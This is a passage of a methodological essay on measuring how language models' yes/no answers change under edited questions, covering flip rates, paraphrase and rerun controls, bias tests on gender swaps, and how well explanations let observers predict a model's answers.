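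A question can also have no right answer because it assumes something false, which linguists call a false presupposition. Hong and Roth illustrate one type of edit with "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" If the question is about the present, neither yes nor no is right, because France has no king. The edited version asks whether a president would visit if France had one instead, but it doesn't give enough information to tell what the president would do. Paranjape and colleagues warn that even changing a date can leave a question without a right answer, as in "Who captained the club in 2050?"

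Questions with false presuppositions are common outside research. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) found them in *CREPE* to be about a quarter of the questions they collected from a Reddit forum. One person asked how power plants store current, but power plants don't store it. Yu and colleagues treat correcting the false assumption as the right response. Two people labelled each question, and a third settled disagreements, which arose mainly because the first two interpreted the question or comment differently or had different background knowledge.

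People don't always agree on whether a presupposition is false. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), two annotators agreed on 85% of 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot, after the first annotator had discarded the questions that could not be decided.

Models are a poor substitute for human judges when an edited question may contain a false presupposition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on questions from *CREPE* and found that their confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling false presuppositions from true ones. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound worked only slightly better for most of them. A judge model may therefore confidently answer yes or no when neither is correct.

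The simplest remedy is to give both the annotators and the model under test a third option, that the question has no yes or no answer. If a model answers yes to a sound original and then points out the false assumption in the edited version, it has made a required flip. If the test allows only yes and no, the required-flip and unwarranted-flip rates should exclude these pairs, but the label flip rate can still include them because it only describes what the model does. An edited question that is only ambiguous is easier to fix. Adding "over 50 metres from a standing start" to the question about the cheetah and the sports car makes clear which race is meant, although the original question then needs the same words.

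## Separating a response to the edit from general instability

Even when everyone agrees on the correct answer to an edited question, a model may change its answer for a reason unrelated to the edit's meaning. Suppose "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" and the model's answer changes from no to yes. The model may have responded to the new meaning. It may also have responded only to the new wording, in which case a rewording that keeps the original meaning, such as "Can every bird fly?", might have changed its answer too. Or the answer may vary between runs, because most models pick each token partly at random.

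Two controls help to tell these explanations apart:

| What the researcher runs | Does the meaning change? | Does the wording change? | Can sampling vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited question | yes | yes | yes |
| A paraphrase that changes as many tokens | no | yes | yes |
| The original question again | no | no | yes |

If the model's label flips no more often on edited questions than on paraphrases, the flips are not evidence that the model responded to the change in meaning.

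### Running the same prompt again

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often models give different answers to the same input. They gave a model served as Claude Haiku 4.5 sixteen invented patient descriptions, ten times each, and recorded six yes/no decisions about every patient. Across all pairs of runs, the decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons, a rate they call the instability floor. The floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for being cautious with controlled substances, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so one model's floor is a poor estimate of another's.

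All ten runs agreed on 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, so the disagreement that makes up the floor came entirely from the other 21. A test set with many questions near the model's boundary will therefore have a high floor.

The floor cannot simply be subtracted from a flip rate to find the size of an effect. If a model answers yes to the original question with probability p₀ and to the edited one with probability p₁, two single runs differ with probability p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀). Bellibatlu and colleagues rewrite this as

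flip probability = ½ [2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

Flip rates detect large effects of an edit well but small ones poorly. Each question has a floor, which is the probability that two answers to it differ when nothing is edited. The flip probability between the original and edited questions is the average of their floors plus the square of the change in the probability of yes. An edit that moves the probability of yes from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore raises the flip probability only from 0.49 to 0.50, a difference no ordinary study could detect. An edit that moves it from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the flip probability from 0.18 to 0.82.

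The formula also shows why researchers should rerun the edited question as well as the original. If the edit raises the probability of yes from 0.5 to 0.9, the two answers differ half the time. The floor for the original question is also 0.5, so a researcher who measured only that floor would conclude that the edit had no effect.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, reduces the floor but may not remove it. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, it removed all disagreement in three of the four models they ran on their own computer and 89% of it in the fourth. Disagreement remained in 2.3% of comparisons for a model hosted by an outside company. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports similar results for judge models. GPT-4o mini's flip rate on repeated prompts fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The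 usual explanation for the remaining disagreement is that servers process many requests together, and the mix slightly changes how the arithmetic is rounded.

A model that people use at a higher temperature also needs testing at that temperature. At temperature zero, a shift in the probability of yes from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the answer every time, while at ordinary settings it hardly changes how often the model answers yes.

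Another remedy is to run each question several times and take the majority answer. With five runs, this removed 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's floor. Voting works well when the model gives one answer much more often than the other, but it doesn't help when yes and no are equally likely. If the probability of yes is 0.8, two single runs differ 32% of the time, but two majorities of five differ only 11%.

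Voting also changes what the study measures. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that averaging over runs keeps the expected score the same, while majority voting can change it. A researcher who wants to know how often a user would see a flip should therefore compare every run of the original question with every run of the edited one and average the results. More runs can also make a study much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that with one run each, two models tested on the same questions must differ by about 8 points for the result to be significant, but with averaging they need to differ by only 2 to 4. Extra runs reduce the noise from sampling answers, but not the uncertainty from having few questions.

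### Flips caused by wording

Flips can occur even without sampling. The twelve flips in *perturber* come from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The researchers took each model's answer to be the fixed option it scored highest, so the models didn't write anything out. One model correctly chose wind when asked "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", but chose snow when "off" replaced "of". Doubling a space in "Which of these objects is opaque?" changed another answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Stretching two words in "Which is a renewable resource?" changed trees to aluminum.

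These examples show that harmless edits can flip answers, but not how often, because the researchers picked them as illustrations. The fifty or so changed answers per model mentioned earlier came from substituting commonly confused words, such as "off" for "of", and make up about 4% of the 1,172 questions.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how full paraphrases affected 13 models' answers to factual questions and mathematics problems. To keep the meaning constant, the researchers checked each paraphrase with a judge model and a separate entailment model. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs judged that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning. The researchers graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings. The two differed on up to 23% of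 questions. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy changed by only half a percentage point, but the grade changed on 16.5% of questions.

This differs slightly from a label flip rate because a change from one wrong answer to another leaves the grade the same. The models ran with deterministic settings, but some were hosted, so a few of the changes may come from the residual noise described above. The models are also old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

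Some published paraphrase flip rates look much higher because of how flips are counted. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer. This raises the rate just as repeated attempts at an edit do, so a baseline for single edits should use the flip rate averaged over paraphrases.

Paraphrases, like reruns, mostly flip answers that the model is unsure about. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model on questions about chest X-rays, and rewording flipped 114 of 861 answers. When a flipped answer and a stable one were picked at random, the model was more uncertain about the flipped one 82% of the time, as measured by the entropy of its answer probabilities on a single run. A baseline flip rate from paraphrases of easy questions would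 therefore be too low for a test made of hard ones, so the baseline should use paraphrases of the same questions that are edited.

### A gender swap compared with a paraphrase

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much a paraphrase baseline can change a conclusion. They took 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, leaving out cases in which the patient's gender mattered clinically, and swapped every gendered term, such as "he" and "she". An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, which would look like clear evidence of gender bias without a control.

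As a control, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one sentence in each description to change about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. The paraphrases flipped 14.1% of answers. This differed from the gender swap by about 7 answers out of 919, which was not significant (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter version flipped less often, on 7.4% of gender swaps and 6.0% of paraphrases, but the difference between the two was significant (p = 0.04).

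Both models could have the same small response to gender, even though their results look different. Judging by the p-values, the 95% interval for the excess over paraphrases runs from about −2 to 3 points for the smaller model and from about 0 to 3 points for the larger one. The same response would be easier to detect in the larger model because that model has less general instability.

Matching the number of changed tokens matters because paraphrases that change more tokens cause more flips. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions at five levels, from 5% to 60% of tokens changed, and asked Llama 3.1 8B three yes/no questions about each patient. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14% for whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% for whether the patient should visit a clinic or emergency department. It stayed flat for whether the patient needed resources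 such as laboratory tests, because the model answered yes to that question 99% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 descriptions, but a paraphrase that changes 40% of the tokens is a poor control for an edit that changes 3%.

Yang and colleagues then reexamined *MedPerturb*, a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues which had reported that a patient's gender and style of writing influenced models more than they influenced human experts. They used the same three questions and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. They compared these edits with matched paraphrases on two Llama models, using five measures of change, for a total of 120 comparisons. After correction for multiple testing, only 5 differences were significant, all for colourful language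 on the smaller model. The largest was in the question about managing at home, where the flip rate was 17 percentage points higher for colourful language than for the paraphrases.

The paraphrases closely matched the size of the gender edits but not of the style edits. In one message, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping the gender changes one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaces "somewhat" with "fairly". The colourful version of the same message required 222 token changes, but the closest paraphrase had only 142. Of the 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, 153 had paraphrases that changed too few. An edit can more easily exceed the effect of a smaller paraphrase, so the lack of significant results for uncertain phrases is convincing, but part of the effect of colourful language may come from its length.

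Rerunning the prompt would not have been enough as a control. Yang and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each version, and in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edited version's answers differed from the original's by more than chance. But 12 of those 14 showed no significant difference from the matched paraphrases. The paraphrase comparison used different statistics and was a stricter test, so these 12 effects may not all be due to wording. Still, with only the rerun control, Yang and colleagues would have reported that swapping gender affected the larger model on two of the three questions.

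A control this strict might hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues swapped the gender again but asked "Is this patient male?" The effect was still clear, with the smaller model flipping in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, 84 and 96 points above their paraphrase baselines. They also tried an edit that should have no effect, asking the same question after making the patient one year older. This edit differed little from the paraphrases. One of the five measures was barely significant on the smaller model, and the flip rate was not significant.

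### Shifts that stay on one side of the boundary

A flip rate misses edits that make a model less confident without changing its answer. For example, if the probability of yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most probable answer is still yes, so there is no flip.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) raised this problem earlier for tests of whether models' explanations are faithful. A test based on flips counts a change in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% but misses one from 1% to 49%. Siegel and colleagues instead used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the answers.

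Yang and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Let P be the model's answer probabilities for the original question, Q its probabilities for the edited question, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where the sums run over the possible answers k. The JSD is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions have no possible answer in common.

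For the drop from 0.95 to 0.85, P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10). The first sum is 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.10), which is 0.024. The second is 0.85 log₂(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.10), which is 0.018. The JSD is half the total of the two sums, which is 0.021.

| Probability of yes | Flip? | Total variation distance | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
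| 0.49 to 0.51 | yes | 0.02 | 0.0003 | +0.08 |
| 0.95 to 0.85 | no | 0.10 | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.01 to 0.49 | no | 0.48 | 0.27 | +4.56 |

The log-odds in the last column are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. They are signed, so they show both the direction and size of a shift.

Yang and colleagues used log-odds to look for a known stereotype. They showed the model Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. Swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 points more answers than paraphrasing did. That was statistically significant, but so small that one might call the model unbiased. They then fitted the regression

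Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" compared with the baseline version, dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The estimate of β was about −0.5, so making a person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit.

For a biography exactly on the boundary, that half-unit shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 0.50 to 0.38. But few biographies were near the boundary. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units, so the shift rarely changed the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was no longer significant (p = 0.09), while the regression still showed a clear effect.

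The direction of flips can be informative even without probabilities. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to score the urgency of over 9,000 emergency cases before and after swapping the patient's gender and changing the first name to match. Depending on the model, the score changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent score about twice as often as the male version. Random variation would favour neither, so this is good evidence of bias. Nemotron 3 Super had the highest flip rate, but its flips were split almost evenly between the two directions, as one would expect from general instability. An even split doesn't rule out bias, though, because gender may raise the score in some cases and lower it in others.

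### Procedure

A study that uses both controls can proceed as follows:

1. For each edit, count the share of tokens it changes and write a paraphrase of the original that changes the same share. Yang and colleagues allowed a difference of half a percentage point. When GPT-5.2 couldn't achieve that in 50 attempts, they generally took the closest attempt that did not change too many tokens. Several paraphrases per question give a steadier baseline, provided that the rate is their average.
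2. Have people check that the paraphrases keep the meaning and the correct answer.
3. Run the original, the edited question and the paraphrase an odd number of times each, at the settings people will use. Mix the order of the runs, in case the provider changes the model partway through. Take the majority answer for each version.
4. For the rerun control, take majorities from two separate groups of runs of the same question and count how often they differ. Do this for the edited questions too.
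5. Compare the edits with the paraphrases using a paired bootstrap, which resamples whole questions as described earlier and so keeps each question's edit and paraphrase together. Yang and colleagues computed the difference between the two flip rates in 1,000 resamples and took the share of differences at or below zero as the p-value. McNemar's test also works if each question has one edit and one paraphrase.
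6. If the model's probabilities are available, compute the JSD between the original and each of the other two versions, and compare the results question by question with a paired t-test. If there is reason to expect a shift in a particular direction, use the regression as well.

### Edits that should change the answer

The gender swaps in MedQA and *MedPerturb* should not change the answer, so their ideal flip rate is 0. A rate no higher than the paraphrase baseline is reassuring about the effect of gender, but not about the model's stability. For an edit that should change the answer, the ideal rate is 1, and a rate no higher than the baseline is a bad result because it gives no evidence that the model responded to the change in meaning.

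The same controls work in both cases. For the question "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender is an answer-changing edit. The smaller model's required-flip rate was 0.87, and its paraphrase baseline was 0.03.

Suppose that Models 1 and 2 from the earlier example face 60 yes/no questions, each with an answer-changing edit and a matched paraphrase, and that their flip rates are the same as before:

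| | Edits | Paraphrases | Reruns | Edits minus paraphrases (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 36 (0.60) | 9 (0.15) | 3 (0.05) | 0.45 (0.31 to 0.59) |
| Model 2 | 24 (0.40) | 27 (0.45) | 21 (0.35) | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.11) |

The intervals assume that Model 1 flipped only on the edit for 29 questions and only on the paraphrase for 2, and that for Model 2 these numbers were 10 and 13.

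Model 1 clearly responds to the edits. Model 2 flips its answers just as often on paraphrases that change nothing important as on edits that require a flip, so its required-flip rate of 0.40 isn't evidence of partial success. Its reruns show that most of this instability comes from sampling, so more runs per question might reveal a response to the edits. If its rerun rate had been close to zero, more runs wouldn't have helped.

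The difference of 0.45 doesn't mean that Model 1 responded to the meaning of 45% of the edits. On yes/no questions, instability can cancel a required flip as well as cause one. Suppose that the meaning of an edit reverses the answer with probability m, and that instability independently reverses it with probability u. The model flips only if exactly one of these happens, so the required-flip rate is

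r = m(1 − u) + (1 − m)u

and therefore

m = (r − u) / (1 − 2u)

For Model 1, this gives 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. This estimate is rough because the independence assumption is doubtful: both kinds of flip are more likely near the boundary. The formula is also unreliable when u is close to 0.5, as it is for Model 2. Reporting both rates, with the interval for their difference, is better.

Flip rates are more useful for answer-changing edits than for gender swaps. A model that handles the edit correctly should move from a confident no to a confident yes, which makes the squared term in the earlier formula close to 1. Probabilities still help when the answer does not flip. A model whose probability of yes rises from 0.05 to 0.45 has responded to the edit, while one that stays at 0.05 may not have. The matched paraphrase is less important when an edit changes only a word or two and the required-flip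 rate is near 1, because such a small change in wording seldom causes that many flips by itself. It matters most for intermediate rates like Model 2's.

### Limits of the controls

A paraphrase may change the meaning without anyone noticing. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), one question asked "Which two terms are used to describe weather?", and the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" was paraphrased as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The facts are the same, but the new version is no longer two terms, and both annotators objected. Yang and colleagues warn that even a slight rewording of a medical text can make a symptom sound more serious or a patient less reliable. Such mistakes usually raise the baseline, which makes a real response to the edit harder to detect. They can make a model look worse than it is on required flips and less biased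 than it is on gender swaps.

Many deployed models don't return the probabilities that the more sensitive measures need. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to over 500 models, returned log probabilities. These also varied between identical requests, so they need their own rerun control. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI dropped log probabilities from its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never provided them, and Google provides them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

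Researchers can instead estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but this takes many runs. If the true probability is 0.5, ten runs estimate it only to within about 0.3, and 100 runs to within about 0.1. For models that reason before answering, repeated runs may be better anyway, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model happened to write.

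A non-significant result does not prove that the edit had no effect. The MedQA result for the smaller model is compatible with anything from no response to gender to an excess of about 3 points. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. *GENIE* (2026), a paper on measuring the novelty of stories, does this for paraphrases with two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% interval lies within the chosen limits. For the smaller model on MedQA, that interval runs from about −1 to 3 points, so the gender swap and the paraphrase count as equivalent with a limit of 5 points but not 2.

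A null result can also come from a test that ignores direction. Yang and colleagues reanalysed *DiscrimEval*, a set of 70 decisions such as whether to approve a request, and compared 14 changes to a person's age, race or gender with matched paraphrases. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of yes by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 changes had a significant effect on either model. The tests measured only how far the answers moved, and paraphrases could move them just as far, up in some cases and down in others. The change of race moved them mostly up. That would still be a consistent difference in how the model treats people, and detecting it would require a signed test like the one on the biographies.

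## A worked case with seven sets of edited yes/no questions

In a January 2026 study, Hong and Roth report flip rates for seven sets of edited questions and measure how much each set reveals about the value of a model's explanations. Readers can compare the two results to see whether sets with more flips are more informative.

### Counterfactual simulatability

The second measurement is counterfactual simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a model's answers to edited questions, with or without its explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this older idea to free-text explanations. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is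 correct.

Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of edited questions on which the answer an observer infers from the model's explanation matches the model's actual answer. They left out questions for which the explanation implied no answer. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions, precision was about 80%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. As a check, the researchers had models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. How convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision.

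A precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped, because an observer might have guessed most of the answers without it. Hong and Roth therefore ask for each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain is the second accuracy minus the first.

### The seven sets

The questions come from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 short yes/no questions that require unstated facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the questions and explained their answers in two ways. They reasoned before answering (chain of thought) or justified the answer afterwards (post hoc). Each model also wrote a set of edited questions by free generation.

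The other four sets use fixed types of edit: an "if" clause that reverses a background assumption (a presupposition flip), added context, word substitution and a change along a scale. Hong and Roth based these types on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include being truthful and relevant.

| Set | Distance from original | Label flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.777 | 0.497 |
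| Written by GPT-4 | 0.713 | 0.525 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.634 | 0.517 |
| Presupposition flip | 1.480 | 0.534 |
| Added context | 1.255 | 0.349 |
| Word substitution | 0.203 | 0.401 |
| Scalar change | 0.184 | 0.397 |

Hong and Roth call the distance "textual similarity", which is easy to misread because a low value means that the two questions are close. It is a word-level edit distance, but some of their values are above 1, which would be impossible if they had divided by the length of the longer text, as in the definition given earlier. They probably divided by the length of the original question. One original question is "Can you substitute the pins in a bowling alley lane with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars?" The edited version adds the condition that someone has modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The edit takes 22 word changes, which gives 1.57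 when divided by the 14 words of the original and 0.73 when divided by the 30 words of the edited version.

### Reading the flip rates

The four highest rates, from 0.497 to 0.534, are close to the chance rate of 0.5 for evenly split yes/no answers. This is unsurprising for the three sets written by models, since the prompt included no instruction to change the answer.

A rate of 0.534 is harder to explain for presupposition flips, because GPT-4 was prompted to reverse the answer. Part of the shortfall may come from questions the model first got wrong, since answering the edited version correctly is then not a flip. The gold-label flip rate avoids this problem and is higher, at 0.629. But that rate would have been 1 if GPT-4 had reversed every correct answer and the model had then answered every edited question correctly, so some edits must have failed or the model must have answered some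 edited questions wrongly. Hong and Roth didn't label the edited questions, so the rates can't show which happened more often.

Added context should rarely change the correct answer. If it never did, the gold-label flip rate of 0.350 would mean that the model got 35% of the questions wrong even when given the necessary facts. Chen and colleagues' models got only about 24% of StrategyQA questions wrong without those facts. Either the model used for the flip rates was weaker, the added context confused it, or the context changed some correct answers. Hong and Roth do not specify which model's answers they used.

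Word substitution and scalar change come closest to the small, label-flipping edits that Hong and Roth recommend. They change the equivalent of about one word in five and flip about 40% of answers. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, paraphrases flipped only 14% of the smaller model's answers, so general instability probably doesn't explain all the flips here. But both sets mix edits that change the correct answer with edits that preserve it, and the study has no paraphrase baseline or repeated runs, so it is unclear how many flips were responses to meaning.

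### The observer who always guesses "same answer"

An observer can predict many answers without understanding the model at all. Someone who always guesses that the model will repeat its first answer is right whenever it does not flip, so

accuracy of always guessing "same answer" = 1 − LFR

This guess is right 65% of the time on added context. The answers in a set with a low flip rate are therefore easy to predict, so an explanation can't improve the predictions as much.

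Hong and Roth showed the effect in a human study, in which they asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to edited versions of 50 questions. The volunteers had to choose yes or no even when they were unsure.

| Set | Always "same answer" | People, no explanation | People, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.503 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.475 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
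| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.483 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Presupposition flip | 0.466 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Added context | 0.651 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Word substitution | 0.599 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Scalar change | 0.603 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The first column comes from the flip rates of the full sets, so it is only a rough guide to the 50 questions that people saw. Even so, its correlation with people's accuracy without explanations is 0.91 across the seven sets. In their written comments, many participants said they expected the same answer because the edited question was nearly a paraphrase of the original. The instructions had suggested this rule, and had also suggested expecting the opposite answer when the edit reversed a condition.

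People did worse than a coin toss on presupposition flips, with an accuracy of 0.36 over 100 predictions (95% interval 0.27 to 0.46). They may have expected a reversed condition to reverse the answer more often than it did. Explanations of the original answer helped little because they seldom mentioned the condition that the edit changed. One participant, trying to predict whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, noted that the explanation included the phrase "if all conditions align" but that the conditions were different in the edited question.

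Overall accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634 with explanations, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. If the predictions were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −0.03 to 0.07, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

### What explanations added for the judge models

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. They predicted another model's answers instead of deciding which answers were correct. The table shows GPT-4.1's results when predicting GPT-4's answers, averaged over the two kinds of explanation and ordered by gain.

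| Set | Label flip rate | Accuracy, no explanation | Gain | Gain ÷ room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar change | 0.397 | 0.44 | 0.221 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition flip | 0.534 | 0.54 | 0.216 | 0.47 |
| Word substitution | 0.401 | 0.33 | 0.203 | 0.30 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.497 | 0.49 | 0.202 | 0.40 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.517 | 0.60 | 0.187 | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.525 | 0.64 | 0.167 | 0.47 |
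| Added context | 0.349 | 0.81 | 0.014 | 0.07 |

The added-context set has the lowest flip rate and the lowest gain, but flip rates do not predict the order of gains among the other six sets. The scalar-change set has the second-lowest flip rate and the highest gain. The correlation between flip rate and gain is 0.53 across all seven sets and −0.49 without the added-context set, so the positive correlation depends on a single set.

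The last column changes this picture. It divides the gain by the most that accuracy could still have risen, a correction that Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

By this measure, sets with higher flip rates do tend to have higher gains, with a correlation of 0.86, or 0.84 without added context. Seven sets are too few to settle whether flip rates track usefulness, but the answer clearly depends on how one measures usefulness.

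Both versions of the gain have a further problem because the judges, unlike the human participants, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong prediction. Accuracy is therefore the share of questions on which the judge guessed, multiplied by its accuracy on those guesses. For scalar changes, explanations raised the share of questions guessed from 0.52 to 0.75, but accuracy on those guesses only from 0.84 to 0.87. The other sets are similar. Explanations mostly made the judge guess more often, and its guesses were already fairly accurate without them.

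Some of the published figures are also doubtful. With GPT-4's post-hoc explanations, the stronger judge's published accuracy on word substitution is 0.561, but the judge guessed on only 0.528 of the questions, so it can't have been right on 0.561 of them. Multiplying the two component figures gives 0.468. Recomputing the average gain for word substitution this way lowers it from 0.203 to about 0.16 and moves word substitution from third place to sixth. The gains for scalar changes, presupposition flips and GPT-3.5's questions then all lie between 0.20 and 0.21.

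The scalar result is also odd because the judge's accuracy before it saw any explanation was 0.329 in the chain-of-thought condition and 0.553 in the post-hoc one. GPT-4's own answers may have differed between the two conditions, which could explain the gap, but the gap is as large as the gain. For the other six sets, the gap is at most about 0.04.

The judges are not a good substitute for people either. When a judge and a person both predicted yes or no for the same question, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

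Hong and Roth also measured anchoring, which is how often a judge predicts that the model will repeat its original answer. With explanations, the stronger judge anchored less often, especially when GPT-4's original answer was wrong. In those cases, the rate fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on the sets written by models. Because the judge's task is to predict the model's answer, predicting the same answer is a mistake only if the model flips. Hong and Roth regard anchoring to a wrong answer as clearly undesirable, but a model that is wrong about the original question may well be wrong in the same way about the edited one.

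These results support the paper's caveat that flip rate and textual distance only approximate the quality of edited questions. Added context has the second-largest distance but the smallest gain for the judge, while scalar change has the smallest distance and, as published, the largest gain.

### Later tests of simulatability

Mayne and colleagues object to free generation mainly because the resulting questions may test something other than the explanation. In their example, taken from Chen and colleagues, a model compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

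Mayne and colleagues instead paired real records, such as descriptions of heart patients, that differ in at most two features. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs. The observers, five other language models, made 11% to 37% fewer errors with the explanations than without them. In one failure, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It did nothing, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, though nothing in its explanation suggested that it would.

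Some flips are unpredictable because the model's answers vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues estimate that an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would remove only 78% of the errors.

An explanation can also help an observer by supplying facts about the question instead of information about the model. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using pairs of questions about the same passage instead of edits. Llama 3's chain of thought raised a judge's accuracy in predicting Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points, and in predicting two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit was therefore not specific to the model that wrote the explanation. Post-hoc explanations raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, although the two kinds of explanation had performed about equally well in the January study.

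Explanations did even worse on open-ended prompts that had produced unusual behaviour or mistakes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models helped none of five observers. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak observers but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Asking a model to predict its own flips

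The model itself can also be the observer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) show a model an original prompt and an edited one, and ask it whether its answer would change. They then run both prompts and compare the most common answer to each. Like the label flip rate, this comparison doesn't depend on the correct answer. The task is one of nine in their main benchmark, and its prompts cover mathematics, coding, safety and social bias.

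If flips are rare, a model can score well by always guessing "same answer", even if it can't predict which edits will change its answer. This guess would score 0.95 for a model that flips on 5% of edits, but 0.50 for one that flips on half of them. Six leading models averaged 0.756 on this task in one comparison, but that average is hard to interpret without their flip rates. If 24.4% of the edits had caused flips, always predicting no flip would have scored the same.

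Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant guess. For a flip rate f, this gives

skill = accuracy − max(f, 1 − f)

The model that scores 0.95 with a flip rate of 0.05 has a skill of 0, while one that scores 0.70 with a flip rate of 0.50 has a skill of 0.20. A negative skill means the model would have done better by giving the same prediction every time.

The correction removes the reward for constant guessing, but it doesn't make models fully comparable. A perfect predictor would have a skill of 0.50 if half the edits caused flips, but only 0.05 if one in twenty did. Dividing skill by its highest possible value, as Mayne and colleagues do, would give a score of 1 in both cases, although the result would be unstable when few edits cause flips. The same limit affects the benchmark's overall ranking of 18 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average skill, 0.147, but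 no model can reach 1 on a task where a constant guess scores above zero.

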